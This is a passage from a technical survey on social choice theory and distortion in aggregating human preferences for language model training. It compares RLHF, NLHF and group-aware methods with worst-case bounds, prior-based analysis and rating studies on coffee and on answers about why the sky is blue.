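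In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian and colleagues prove that the worst case always has this all-or-nothing form. When each person's utilities sum to 1, each person rates their top r responses at 1/r and the rest at 0, where r can differ between people. A policy's distortion exceeds a number t if, in some population that fits the rankings, a response's average utility is more than t times the policy's. The difference between that response's average utility and t times the policy's is an average over people, so an adversary can maximize it by choosing each person's utilities separately. Any utilities that fit a person's ranking are a weighted average of the all-or-nothing ones, so at least one of those makes the difference at least as large.

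The adversary therefore has only m options per person, and finding the best lottery becomes a linear program, which means minimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the example, let X and Y be the probabilities of x and y, each multiplied by the distortion. The program minimizes X + Y subject to

0.3X + 0.7Y ≥ 0.7

0.8X + 0.2Y ≥ 0.8.

Each line requires the policy's average utility, multiplied by the distortion, to be at least the best average utility in one of the two populations. The solution is X = 0.84 and Y = 0.64. The distortion is their sum, 1.48, and the probability of x is X divided by that sum, or 57 percent.

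Boutilier and co-authors had already shown how to compute the optimal lottery with a single linear program, but its size grows with the number of people times m². The size of Ebadian and colleagues' program grows only with the number of people times m. They also give a fast way to compute the distortion of a lottery chosen by another rule, so a developer can keep a familiar rule and still check how risky its result is on the actual votes.

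The program can give a guarantee where standard rules fail completely. In the earlier profile of three voters and four alternatives, Borda and the maximal lottery elect c, everyone's second choice. The optimal lottery gives c a probability of 22 percent and each of the others 26 percent, which limits the distortion to 2.09. But choosing among the four uniformly at random, without using the votes, limits it to 2.11. With the 60–40 split, a coin flip guarantees 1.6, not much worse than the optimal 1.48. Rankings alone exclude so few populations that the lottery with the best guarantee is often close to one that ignores them.

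### What a clear win rate rules out

Those programs need a complete, error-free ranking from each person, but developers of language models usually have noisy comparisons pooled across many people. Halpern and colleagues define distortion for this case in the same way, as the largest ratio over all populations whose choices would produce the observed win rates.

The case of two responses is easy to calculate. Suppose comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 4.595, and utilities lie between 0 and 1 with no requirement on their sum. Suppose also that the developer chooses x because it wins most of the comparisons.

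| Win rate of x against y | Worst ratio of y's average utility to x's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.34 |
| 55% | 1.55 |
| 60% | 1.13 |
| 62% or more | Below 1, so x is better |

When x beats y in 60 percent of comparisons, the worst-case population has 28 percent of people who rate y 1 and x 0, while everyone else rates x 0.34 and y 0. Above 62 percent, too few people can strongly prefer y, so x must have the higher average utility. If one response wins at least 62 percent of its comparisons with every rival, it is the best response, and NLHF without a KL limit returns it, giving a distortion of exactly 1.

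This makes the worst-case bound much less worrying for prompts with a clear winner, and a modest number of labels can be enough to establish one. With 400 labels on a pair, an observed win rate of 67 percent puts the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval just above 62 percent. The required win rate still depends on β, however. At β = 40, x would have to win 89 percent of comparisons before the developer could be sure it was better. The method is also of little help on contested prompts, where win rates near one half are consistent with the full range of populations.

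### Utilities built from known features

Win rates restrict each pair of responses separately, but people's opinions of similar responses are usually related. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses this relation. It describes each response with d features and each person with d weights, and a person's utility for a response is the sum of each feature times its weight. No feature or weight is negative, and each response's features sum to 1, as do each person's weights. If a response is 70 percent practical advice and 30 percent theory, someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on practical advice and 0.2 on theory gets a utility of 0.62 from it.

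People rank the responses without error, and the guarantees depend on the number of features instead of the number of responses.

| | Rule may randomize | Rule must pick one response |
|---|---|---|
| Rule knows the features | Order √d, the best possible | At most order d³, at least order d² |
| Rule sees only rankings | At most order d | No bound in d known |

This suits language models, because adding paraphrases of an answer doesn't weaken the guarantee, as it does under the unit-sum convention.

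The rule that achieves order √d combines two lotteries. Half the time, it draws from a mix of responses whose features are as evenly balanced as possible, which gives every person an average utility of at least 1/d. Otherwise, it picks a random member of a committee of about √d responses. The committee comes from a lottery designed so that, for any response, few people on average prefer it to every committee member. If a response is very popular, the committee probably contains something that most of that response's supporters like at least as much, and if none is, the balanced mix is good enough.

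Ge and colleagues prove an explicit upper bound of 2√d for this rule. With 15 features the bound is 7.7, which is lower than D only when β exceeds about 15. The two bounds use different utility scales and data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that linear structure helps most when annotators make few errors, because D then becomes very large while 2√d stays the same.

The assumptions exclude some populations that a developer may care about. Weights can't be negative, so no feature can make a response less appealing to anyone. A vegetarian's objection to beef has to be represented as a preference for some other feature, such as the absence of meat. Ge and colleagues also assume that each person's weights are a mixture of the responses' feature profiles, so nobody can find every response worthless.

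They also compute the best lottery for a given set of rankings, considering only weights that fit those rankings. Average utility depends on people's weights only through the average weight, so the program only has to search over d numbers to find the worst population for a given lottery. They tried this on movie ratings, with samples of 100 users and 25 movies, and on 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. The optimal rules had lower worst-case distortion than all the standard rules, and their advantage seemed to grow with d. The researchers were surprised that the worst-case distortion on these data fell as they used more features, even though the theoretical lower bounds rise. The features came from compressing the ratings or the text, so the experiments show how the rules behave if utilities are linear in such features, but don't test whether utilities are linear in them.

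### The exact loss of RLHF in a linear model

Linear utilities also make it possible to calculate exactly what RLHF loses, rather than only bound it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses. People's weights on features can be negative and of any size, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is linear in the same features, and the deployed model picks each response with the probability that the fitted reward implies.

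For a given pair, let G be the difference between the two responses' average utilities. Their formula for the loss, compared with always choosing the better response, simplifies to

the average over pairs of |G| × (the probability that the model picks the worse response).

They also prove that if the training pairs have the same distribution as the pairs the model meets in deployment, RLHF gives each person exactly the same expected utility as a much simpler procedure that, for each pair, picks one of the annotators who might have labeled it and follows that annotator's choice. This holds even when the linear reward can't fit every pair's win rate, because the fitting errors cancel when the results are summed over pairs.

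In the example of 51 people who slightly prefer x and 49 who strongly prefer y, G is 0.439. At β = 5, x gets 32 percent of the labels, so the model loses 0.439 × 0.32 = 0.14 in average utility, a distortion of 1.25. Without noise, x gets 51 percent and the distortion is 1.48. Even 1.48 is well below the 2.72 from always choosing x, because a model that samples in proportion to the labels gives the minority its preferred answer almost half the time. The result therefore doesn't describe a model trained until it always gives the highest-reward response.

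Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that following a random person's choices can have unlimited distortion. This is less severe than it sounds, because they set utility to zero at the level of a coin flip between the two responses. In the noise-free example, the loss is 0.22 on either scale, but no finite ratio describes it on theirs because always choosing y is 0.22 better than a coin flip and RLHF is 0.004 worse.

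These results apply to real users only if their utilities are close to linear. The paper compares linear utilities with ones that add a squared term for each feature, using people's choices in four areas. The quadratic version correctly predicted 89.1 percent of withheld choices between kidney patients, against 87.8 percent for the linear one. It did worse for food donations and trolley problems. For language model responses, from the Community Alignment data set, it predicted more choices correctly (77.3 percent against 74.5), but its probabilities were less accurate overall. If the quadratic utilities were the true ones, treating them as linear would lose at most 4 percent of the achievable welfare in any of the four areas. That is encouraging, but squared terms can't reveal a missing feature, and 15 features may well miss much of what people value in a text.

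The theory also suggests reweighting labels as a possible remedy. At the RLHF solution, giving slightly more weight to one person's labels on one pair can raise or lower average utility, and training ensures only that these effects average out to zero. Well-chosen weights can correct the loss, but the developer then needs to know who supplied each label and how much that person cares.

### Different policies for different groups

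A single policy can't do well for two groups that want opposite responses, but a model that can tell the groups apart can give each group the response it wants. Models can often tell them apart if they know a user's settings or past conversations. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee D to this case, with one comparison per person.

Separate groups are easy to handle, because the developer can run NLHF for each one. But groups usually overlap. A user can be a parent, a retiree and a coffee expert, and the three groups' policies would give this person three conflicting lotteries. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would solve the conflict, but 20 groups can have more than a million combinations, most of them with hardly any data.

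Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with higher weights. In the more efficient version, it draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and asks the user to choose. It then shifts the lottery of each of the user's groups toward the winner and away from the loser, within the KL limit. A group's weight rises if its lottery favored the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round. The algorithm doesn't require β, anyone's utilities or the sizes of the groups.

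The weights ensure that no group would do much better in comparisons by using its own lottery instead of the mixture. The updates ensure that no fixed lottery would do much better than the group's own. Together, these mean that no permitted lottery beats the final policy by more than a small error within any group. NLHF has the same property for the population as a whole, so the same inequality gives the same bound. With enough data, every group simultaneously gets at least 1/D of the average utility it would get from the best single lottery for that group. No method can guarantee more in general, because group membership might carry no information about what members want.

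A sharper bound applies when members of a group want similar things. Let W be the highest average utility that one permitted lottery can give the group, and let R be the amount by which average utility would rise if each member could have their own favorite response instead. Ignoring sampling error, the group's distortion is at most

1 / (1 − (D − 1) · R/W).

At β = 4, D is 2.07. If W is 0.70 and R is 0.05, the bound is 1.08. It falls to 1 when R is zero, which happens when a permitted policy can always give the members a favorite they share. The bound is lower than D whenever R is less than W/D, which is about 0.34 in this example.

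The proof applies the linearization lemma to each person's shortfall from their favorite response instead of to their utilities. If everyone got their favorite, all the shortfalls would be zero, so the bend in the choice curve could not distort them.

This proof also works with a single group, so the bound covers NLHF if we treat the whole population as one group. In the example of the 51 and the 49, W is 0.694 and giving everyone their favorite would yield 0.745, so R is 0.051. At β = 5, the guarantee improves from 2.53 to 1.13. At β = 40, the formula gives no bound, and NLHF chooses the worse response.

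Comparisons alone don't reveal R, because it depends on how strongly people feel. A developer has to estimate it from ratings or argue that it must be small. R also includes the utility lost to the KL limit. In the earlier example, the limit keeps the best permitted average utility at 0.38 when 1 was possible, so R is 0.62 even if everyone agrees, and the sharper bound is useless.

GLHF needs more data when groups are small or the list of responses is long, but the number of groups barely affects how much it needs. With six responses, six groups, β = 4 and a KL limit of 0.5, the average utility of a group that makes up a tenth of the users could still fall short by about 0.09 after a million comparisons on one prompt. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm can do well with much less data. In the coffee study, which had a few thousand respondents, its mean worst-group distortion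 was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

Developers must define the groups in advance and be able to recognize members during training and afterward. Halpern and colleagues also worry that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce their views by giving them what they already prefer, an effect that utility figures don't capture.

### Asking annotators for more

D is the best possible guarantee when each person supplies one comparison. Without asking people for their utilities directly, developers can also collect a second comparison, a choice among three responses, or the time a person takes to decide. Halpern and colleagues survey work on all three options. This extra information doesn't help if the developer then pools the labels as usual.

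Asking each person for two comparisons can help distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of all users want short answers and half want long ones. One comparison per person gives a 50–50 split, as it would if nobody cared about length. If each person instead compares two different pairs, and the answers in each pair differ only in length, people with a preference tend to choose the same length both times, while indifferent people do so only half the time. Because the pairs are different, people can't repeat a remembered answer. The inference works only if a person's preference about length carries over from one pair to the next, which linear utilities guarantee.

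Chidambaram and co-authors prove a general version of this for Bradley–Terry choices, and a second paper by Ge and co-authors does so for noise-free choices. Both results assume that utilities are linear in known features. Under further conditions that Halpern and colleagues describe as mild, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how types of people are distributed in the population. Noise-free choices don't determine the overall size of a person's weights, since doubling all of them changes no choice, so average utility still depends on a convention for putting people on the same scale.

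Knowing the distribution of types also lets developers pursue goals other than average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another with the same average gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. A developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first, but single comparisons can't show which one that is.

**Best-of-three choices.** Suppose people are evenly split between x and y, and x′ is a close paraphrase of x. All three pairs have win rates of one half, as they would if the three responses were unrelated and equally popular. Asking people to choose among all three distinguishes these cases, because y gets half the choices in the first and a third in the second. Cherapanamjeri and co-authors show that, under suitable structural conditions, such choices almost completely identify a model in which each person has unobserved utilities that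 may be correlated across responses. Developers have to keep each three-way choice intact, because splitting it into pairwise wins discards this information.

**Response times.** Choices without noise don't show how strongly people prefer an option, but the time they take to choose might. Echenique, Fallah and co-authors study how to estimate preferences from response times, assuming that people decide faster when one option is much better. In the example of the 51 and the 49, x's supporters would hesitate and y's would answer quickly, which would show the developer that the minority cares more. To estimate utilities from these times, the developer needs a model of how decision time depends on the utility gap, and has to distinguish slow readers from people with weak preferences. This is harder for language model responses than for simple choices, because annotators may spend most of the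 recorded time reading two long texts. Annotators paid per label also have a reason to hurry, and their quick answers would look like strong preferences.

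## Estimating expected loss from a model of the population

Average-case analysis starts from a probability distribution over populations, called a prior, and calculates how much average utility a rule loses on a typical draw. It can favor a rule that has no worst-case guarantee. For example, Borda has infinite classical distortion but is the best possible rule under one of the most common priors.

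### From a prior to an expected loss

The researcher chooses a distribution for people's utilities and draws a population from it. Each person's utilities determine how that person ranks the responses. The researcher applies the rule to these rankings and records the average utility of the response it picks and that of the best response. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and averages the results. For simple distributions, a formula can replace the simulation.

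Under the simplest priors, every utility is an independent draw from the same distribution, so each person is equally likely to have any ranking, whatever the others' rankings are. Voting theorists call this an impartial culture.

Expected distortion can mean the average, over all draws, of the ratio of best utility to achieved utility, or it can mean the average best utility divided by the average achieved utility. The choice of definition can change which rule looks better. For example, suppose 70 percent of prompts resemble population A and the rest resemble population B, the two earlier populations in which five people rank red, green and blue.

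| | Average utility | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (picks red) | 0.70 | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Maximal lottery (picks blue) | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Borda delivers more utility than the maximal lottery but scores worse on the average of the ratios, because its ratio of 4.29 in population B outweighs its better results elsewhere. The ratio of the averages always ranks rules by expected utility, since its numerator is the same for every rule, so it suits a developer who cares about total utility.

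In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) use the ratio of the averages and report its highest value over a family of priors. They also describe a definition by Gonczarowski and co-authors, who calculate the ratio separately for each possible set of rankings and report the highest. For the same prior, that figure is at least the ratio of the averages and at most the worst-case distortion.

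### How independent uniform utilities flatter every rule

Suppose 100 people judge 10 responses, and every utility is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A response's average utility then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.029. The best of the 10 responses has an expected average utility of about 0.544, so even a rule that picks at random has an expected distortion of about 1.09.

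| Rule | Expected average utility | Expected distortion | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.500 | 1.09 | 0% |
| Plurality | 0.523 | 1.04 | 52% |
| Borda | 0.542 | 1.004 | 95% |
| Best response | 0.544 | 1 | 100% |

With 10,000 people, the best response averages only 0.504, and random choice has an expected distortion of 1.01. A low expected distortion can therefore arise because the responses hardly differ, so it is weak evidence that the rule is good.

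The last column of the table avoids this problem by showing how much of the gap in average utility between a random response and the best one each rule closes. Researchers have long used this measure for voting rules, and Armstrong and Mattei (2026) call it normalized gain in *Optimal Voting*. For large populations with uniform utilities, Borda's share with m responses is √(m/(m + 1)), which is 87 percent for three responses and 99.5 percent for a hundred. Plurality's share falls from 75 to 17 percent over the same range.

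Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, found that Borda is much more effective than plurality with three or more candidates, and about as effective as any voting system can be with many candidates. Weber also proved that, for uniform utilities, Borda is asymptotically the best of the scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a person's ranking.

In *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation*, Bordley (1983) compared six voting systems and judged approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, a good choice for mass elections. In *A precise method for evaluating election schemes*, Bordley (1985) used better measures and found that Borda generally did best, followed by Copeland, approval voting and majority rule.

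*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) varied the numbers of voters and candidates and the dimension of the space they were placed in. Borda did well on both of Merrill's criteria and plurality did poorly. Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda, also did well. The maximal lottery agrees with Black's method whenever a Condorcet winner exists, so these simulations give little reason to prefer Borda to the maximal lottery.

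### How the best rule depends on the prior

Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) strengthened Weber's result in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*. They proved that when utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, a scoring rule maximizes expected average utility among all rules that use only rankings, for any number of people and responses.

If someone ranks a response second, the best estimate of its utility for that person is the average second-highest utility under the prior. Adding these estimates over everyone gives the response's expected total utility, so the rule should award points in proportion to them. With m uniform utilities, the estimates are m/(m + 1), (m − 1)/(m + 1) and so on down to 1/(m + 1). These are equally spaced, so the rule is Borda.

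Other distributions give unequal steps in expected value between ranks. If most responses are worth little, the top-ranked ones differ most in value, so the best rule is closer to plurality. If most are worth a lot, the largest differences are near the bottom, and the best rule is closer to veto, which picks the response with the fewest last places.

The prior can therefore determine whether red or blue is better in the five-person example. A first place scores 1 point, a second place w and a third place 0. Red has two first places and three seconds, so it scores 2 + 3w, while blue has three first places and scores 3. Red is the better choice if w exceeds 1/3. If each utility is a uniform random number raised to the power a, then w is 2/(a + 3) with three responses. A higher a means that more responses are nearly worthless.

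| a | Mean utility under the prior | w | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Red |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | Tie |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Blue |

Developers who have only pooled pairwise comparisons can't use most of these rules, which require knowing how often each response ranked first, second and so on. Borda is the exception, because developers can calculate it from pairwise win rates. So under a uniform prior with noise-free choices, unconstrained RLHF loses nothing by using only pairwise data if developers sample all responses equally often.

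### More egalitarian goals

Armstrong and Mattei extend the analysis to other ways of combining people's utilities. They raise each utility to a power p, average the results, and take the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives average utility, and lower values give more weight to people who are badly off. The case p = 0 is defined as the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

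For every finite p, they prove that some scoring rule is optimal in the limit of many voters. Their proof allows one person's utilities for different responses to be correlated, as long as the prior treats all responses alike and different people's utilities are independent. With three responses and uniform utilities, the best points are as follows.

| Goal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
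| Average utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Utility of the worst-off person | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last rule is veto. In a large population, the person who gets the least from a response almost always ranks it last, so the rule should choose the response that the fewest people rank last. Apesteguia and colleagues found a less extreme shift, with 0.75 points for second place, but they used an approximation.

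The worst-off person's utility is a poor guide for a model with many users. If 1,000 people's utilities for ten responses are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the lowest utility is about 0.001 whichever response wins. A developer can learn more by comparing the average utility of different groups, or by using a goal between the average and the minimum, such as the geometric mean.

Armstrong and Mattei also found that randomizing lowers average utility. Among rules that pick each response with probability proportional to its score, the best one for independent voters picks the favorite of a randomly chosen person. In the example with 100 people and 10 responses, this gives an average utility of 0.504, compared with 0.542 for Borda. Under a fixed prior, no lottery can have a higher expected utility than the response that is best in expectation given the rankings. Randomizing protects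 against a worst case, but average-case analysis doesn't measure that benefit.

### A prior under which every rule does badly

Caragiannis and Fehrs also draw every utility independently, but they prove that the expected distortion of every rule that uses only rankings can be of order m. Picking a response at random has distortion at most m, so under their hardest prior the rankings improve on a random pick by at most a constant factor.

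In this prior, each utility is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, where n is the number of people. With 100 people and 10 responses, the probability is 1 in 1,000, so on average only about one person likes any response. The other 99 or so are indifferent but still submit full rankings, in random order, and nothing in the rankings shows which person has a real preference.

| Prior | Rule | Expected distortion | Average utility lost | Share of possible gain |
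|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random choice | 1.09 | 0.044 | 0% |
| Uniform | Borda | 1.004 | 0.002 | 95% |
| Rare 0-or-1 utilities | Random choice | 6.8 | 0.006 | 0% |
| Rare 0-or-1 utilities | Plurality | 4.5 | 0.005 | 9% |

Plurality is practically the optimal rule here, since a second place is worth less than half a percent of a first place.

This result is compatible with the optimality theorems. Apesteguia and colleagues compare rules with one another to identify the best use of rankings. Caragiannis and Fehrs compare the best use of rankings with what someone who knew all the utilities could achieve, and their proof starts from the optimal scoring rule and shows that even this rule does badly by that standard.

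The size of the loss also depends on the prior. Caragiannis and Fehrs let the prior change with the size of the population. In their example, only about one person would like any of the responses, even in a population of a million. If each person instead liked each response with probability 0.1, regardless of population size, random choice among 10 responses would have an expected distortion of only about 1.05 with 10,000 people. They also note that the expected distortion of random choice never exceeds 2 for uniform utilities.

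They also measure the loss as a ratio. Under the rare prior, plurality loses 0.005 in average utility. This is about an eighth of what random choice loses under the uniform prior, where the ratio looks excellent. The share of possible gain is more informative because it correctly shows that rankings reveal a lot under one prior and little under the other.

Apesteguia and colleagues require a continuous distribution of utilities, which excludes utilities of exactly 0 or 1. This condition matters little, because replacing each 0 with a random number just above 0, and each 1 with a random number just below 1, would satisfy it and leave almost the same loss.

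### Asking each person for one utility

One extra question per person removes most of this loss. Caragiannis and Fehrs keep the full rankings and also ask each person for the utility of one response. When there are m responses and each utility is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, they ask about the response in place pm of the person's ranking, rounded down, or about the favorite if pm is below 1. With 10 responses and p = 0.3, each person would rate their third choice. A person who rates it 1 must also value everything ranked above it at 1. The method then picks the response that the most people are known to value at 1.

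The method's expected distortion is at most 27 for any p and any numbers of people and responses, and at most 2.6 when p is below 1/m. In the example with 100 people, the method is to ask each person whether their favorite response is worth anything to them, which lowers the expected distortion from 4.5 to at most 1.07.

The improvement is smaller for other kinds of utilities. A randomized version, still with one question per person, guarantees distortion of order log m for several common distributions, including the exponential. In the worst case, every deterministic method that uses only one question per person has distortion of at least order √m, even when utilities are all 0 or 1.

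The method requires each person's full ranking and a known p, so a developer with scattered pairwise labels couldn't use it directly. Under the rare prior, however, the missing information is whether people care at all, which the developer can find out with a short rating question.

### People who disagree in blocs

A model that draws each person's tastes independently makes disagreement look harmless, because the differences mostly cancel and all responses end up with nearly the same average utility. Real people share tastes with others like them, so their differences don't cancel in this way.

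Suppose the 100 people form blocs of 60 and 40. Everyone in a bloc has the same utilities, and each bloc's utilities for the 10 responses are independent and uniform. People rank the responses without error.

| | 100 independent people | Blocs of 60 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.544 | 0.813 |
| Borda | 0.542 | 0.801 |
| Plurality | 0.523 | 0.745 |
| Random choice | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Each person's utilities have the same distribution in both columns, but the loss from choosing at random is seven times as large with blocs. The maximal lottery does as well as plurality because it always picks the larger bloc's favorite. Borda can pick a response that both blocs rank highly. It remains the optimal rule because a person's ranking still gives the best estimate of their utilities.

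That optimality depends on both blocs having the same amount at stake. If the majority's utilities range only from 0 to 0.1, its favorite has an expected average utility of 0.25, compared with 0.39 for the minority's favorite. Rankings can't reveal this difference in stakes, and a prior that gives everyone the same distribution of utilities rules it out.

*Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) avoids some of the usual independence assumptions. Pivato considers it highly unrealistic to assume that one person's utilities for different alternatives are independent. He proves that in large populations, under certain statistical conditions, Borda, approval voting and rules that elect Condorcet winners all come close to maximizing average utility.

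Pivato also allows some people to care more than others, but when he rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, he treats the intensity of each person's preferences as an independent random number with the same expected value for everyone. Differences in intensity then average out in a large population. They would not if the people who cared most tended to want the same response, as in the earlier example of poorer students who need information about the Pell Grant.

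Bordley's 1985 simulations suggest that the choice of rule matters most in divided populations. When people's utilities were highly correlated, all but two rules did quite well. In a polarized society, a serial dictatorship, which follows one person's ranking and uses other people's rankings only to break ties, did better than every other rule except Borda.

Spatial models are another way to represent shared tastes. Armstrong and Mattei place 100 voters and 20 alternatives at random in a space, and each voter's utility for an alternative falls with the distance between them. The best scores to assign to each rank then differ markedly from those their theory gives for independent voters. When the space is a cube, Borda does almost as well as the best scoring rule their search found, for every goal they tested.

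This is encouraging for Borda, but the model scatters voters evenly through a cube, so they don't form blocs. Like metric distortion, it also leaves out responses that are harmless to most people and unacceptable to a few.

Neither kind of model includes the situation that produces Borda's worst case under Bradley–Terry choices, in which nearly all the responses shown to annotators are versions of one answer. Near-duplicates almost never occur when utilities are independent, so a good average under that prior can't rule out the problem. A developer whose language model often produces paraphrases of the same answer would have to build clusters of similar responses into the prior.

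### Where the prior comes from

An obvious objection to average-case analysis is that its answer depends on the prior. The same five rankings favor red under one prior and blue under another. The expected distortion of the best available rule can also be 1.004 or 4.5, depending on the prior. Armstrong and Mattei acknowledge that there is no reason to expect human utilities to follow any particular textbook distribution. A developer could therefore defend a method by choosing a prior that makes it look good.

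One reply is to fit the prior to data. A developer can ask a sample of people to rate several responses each, then build simulated populations by drawing people from that sample and copying each person's complete set of ratings. Comparisons alone are not enough, because populations with very different utilities can produce the same labels. Keeping each person's ratings together preserves any blocs and any tendency for one group to care more. Drawing each rating separately would lose both and return to the independent model. Even a small sample could rule out the rare prior if most people rated their favorite response well above zero.

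One person's rating of 0.8 may not mean the same as another's. The sample may also miss a small group with a lot at stake.

The other reply is to vary the prior and see where the recommendation changes. In the table of powers, red is the better choice as long as the mean utility is above 0.25, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact distribution. In the two-bloc example, the larger bloc's favorite beats the smaller bloc's unless the larger bloc has less than two thirds as much at stake as the smaller one. Rough evidence may be enough to tell which side of such a threshold a population is on.

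Varying the prior helps only if the range of priors is limited. A prior can put all its probability on a single population, so allowing every prior reproduces the worst-case result. Caragiannis and Fehrs allow only independent 0-or-1 utilities, and even that family contains a prior under which rankings are nearly worthless. The developer therefore needs evidence for the range of priors as well as for the central one. The most useful evidence is about how much different groups have at stake, which rankings do not show.

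## Measuring welfare loss on ratings withheld from training

If people rate the responses, a developer can measure a method's loss of average utility without assuming a prior. The developer trains the method only on comparisons, then scores the result using the ratings as a stand-in for utilities. Brodkey and colleagues ran two such studies, one with people's ratings of coffee and one with a language model's ratings of written answers.

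### From ratings to a distortion figure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect each person's rating of every option and rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1.
2. Split the people into a training set and a test set. For each person in the training set, pick two options and generate a comparison from the ratings. Without noise, the higher-rated option wins and a coin flip settles ties. With noise, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that each option wins.
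3. Train each method on these comparisons alone.
4. Find the lottery that would give the test set the highest average rating within the KL limit, and divide that average by the one the trained policy achieves.

Suppose four coffees have average utilities of 0.65, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40 among the people in the test set, and a policy's KL divergence from a uniform lottery can be at most 0.5. The best permitted lottery serves the first coffee 69 percent of the time and achieves an average utility of 0.61. A policy that swaps the probabilities of the top two coffees achieves 0.56, for a measured distortion of 1.09. The loss of 0.05 in utility is about 0.2 points on a five-point rating scale. Serving all four coffees equally often achieves 0.525, for a distortion of 1.16.

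### Four coffees

The coffee ratings come from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated all four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues set aside the data from 375 people to help choose groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. Their six groups overlap. One contains everyone, and the others are people aged 45 or over, women, people who rate their own coffee expertise at 4 or lower, parents, and people who work from home.

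They divided the people into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They did this with ten different divisions and trained each method 50 times per split, always with one noise-free comparison per person and a KL limit of 0.5. In each run, they compared every group's average utility with what the best permitted lottery for that group would have given it. They recorded the highest of the six groups' distortions and averaged it over all runs.

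| Method | Worst-off group | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, which uses group membership | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.005 |
| Uniform lottery, no training | 1.12 | Above 1.01 |

GLHF can score below 1 because it serves different lotteries to different people, while the benchmark is a single lottery.

The column for everyone together is closest to the distortion that the worst-case theorems cover. NLHF lost only about half a percent of the achievable average utility there, even though noise-free comparisons don't show how strongly each person feels. The bound D is infinite at infinite β, so the low loss comes from the tastes of these particular people. Another population with equally noise-free comparisons could lose far more.

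Part of each worst-group figure is due to chance, because a test set contains only about 48 people aged 45 or over. Even if they liked all four coffees equally, with ratings that vary independently by about 0.3 around an average of 0.5, some coffee would come out ahead by luck. The best lottery for that test set would then look about 6 percent better than any policy chosen beforehand. This affects all the methods in much the same way, so the gaps between them are more reliable than the figures themselves. The gap between NLHF and GLHF was 0.20, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.25.

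GLHF also had the advantage of choosing which pairs to query, while NLHF received random pairs. This explains little of the gap, because GLHF's worst-group distortion rose only from 1.08 to 1.09 when it used random pairs.

### Why training left some groups worse off

NLHF and GLHF without groups both gave the population a higher average utility than the uniform lottery did, but gave several groups a lower one. Suppose 80 percent of tasters rate coffee A at 0.7 and coffee B at 0.5, while the other 20 percent rate A at 0.4 and B at 0.7. If each coffee is served half the time, the minority's average utility is 0.55. A method trained on pooled comparisons learns to serve only A, which raises the population's average from 0.59 to 0.64 but lowers the minority's to 0.40.

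The coffee data fit this explanation. For each pair of coffees, Brodkey and colleagues calculated the margin by which each group preferred one to the other. Among people aged 45 or over, women, and people with less expertise, these margins correlated negatively with the whole sample's. When they loosened the KL limit, NLHF's distortion fell for the whole sample but rose for these three groups, because the policy could move further toward the coffees that most people liked. GLHF's worst-group distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07 as the limit rose from 0.05 to 1.

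In the example with two coffees, a method that knew everyone's utilities would also serve A if it had to maximize average utility with one coffee for everyone. In the coffee study, NLHF's lottery was almost as good for the population as one chosen with full knowledge of the ratings. So most of the loss behind its 1.28 in the worst-off group probably comes from giving everyone the same lottery, and only a little from the information that comparisons leave out. Asking annotators how strongly they feel would barely reduce that loss, whereas knowing which group a user belongs to reduced it a lot.

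### Six answers to one question

In the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" on a scale of 1 to 10. Each request described one of 16 personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Four answers are correct but vary in style and technical detail. The other two are false, including the explanation that the sky reflects the oceans.

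Brodkey and colleagues collected 104 separate ratings of each answer for every persona. They built each synthetic respondent by randomly picking one rating of each answer. After they set some respondents aside to choose groups, 1,497 remained. With noise-free comparisons, the mean worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF, 1.35 for GLHF without groups and 1.74 for the uniform lottery.

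Here, training helped even without groups, because the uniform lottery gives a false answer a third of the time and respondents rarely preferred those answers. Training a single policy helps most when some options are bad for nearly everyone, and can do harm when the options are mostly a matter of taste. However, 1.74 exaggerates what preference training would add in practice, because a developer would normally start from a model that seldom gives false answers, such as that the sky is blue because it reflects the oceans.

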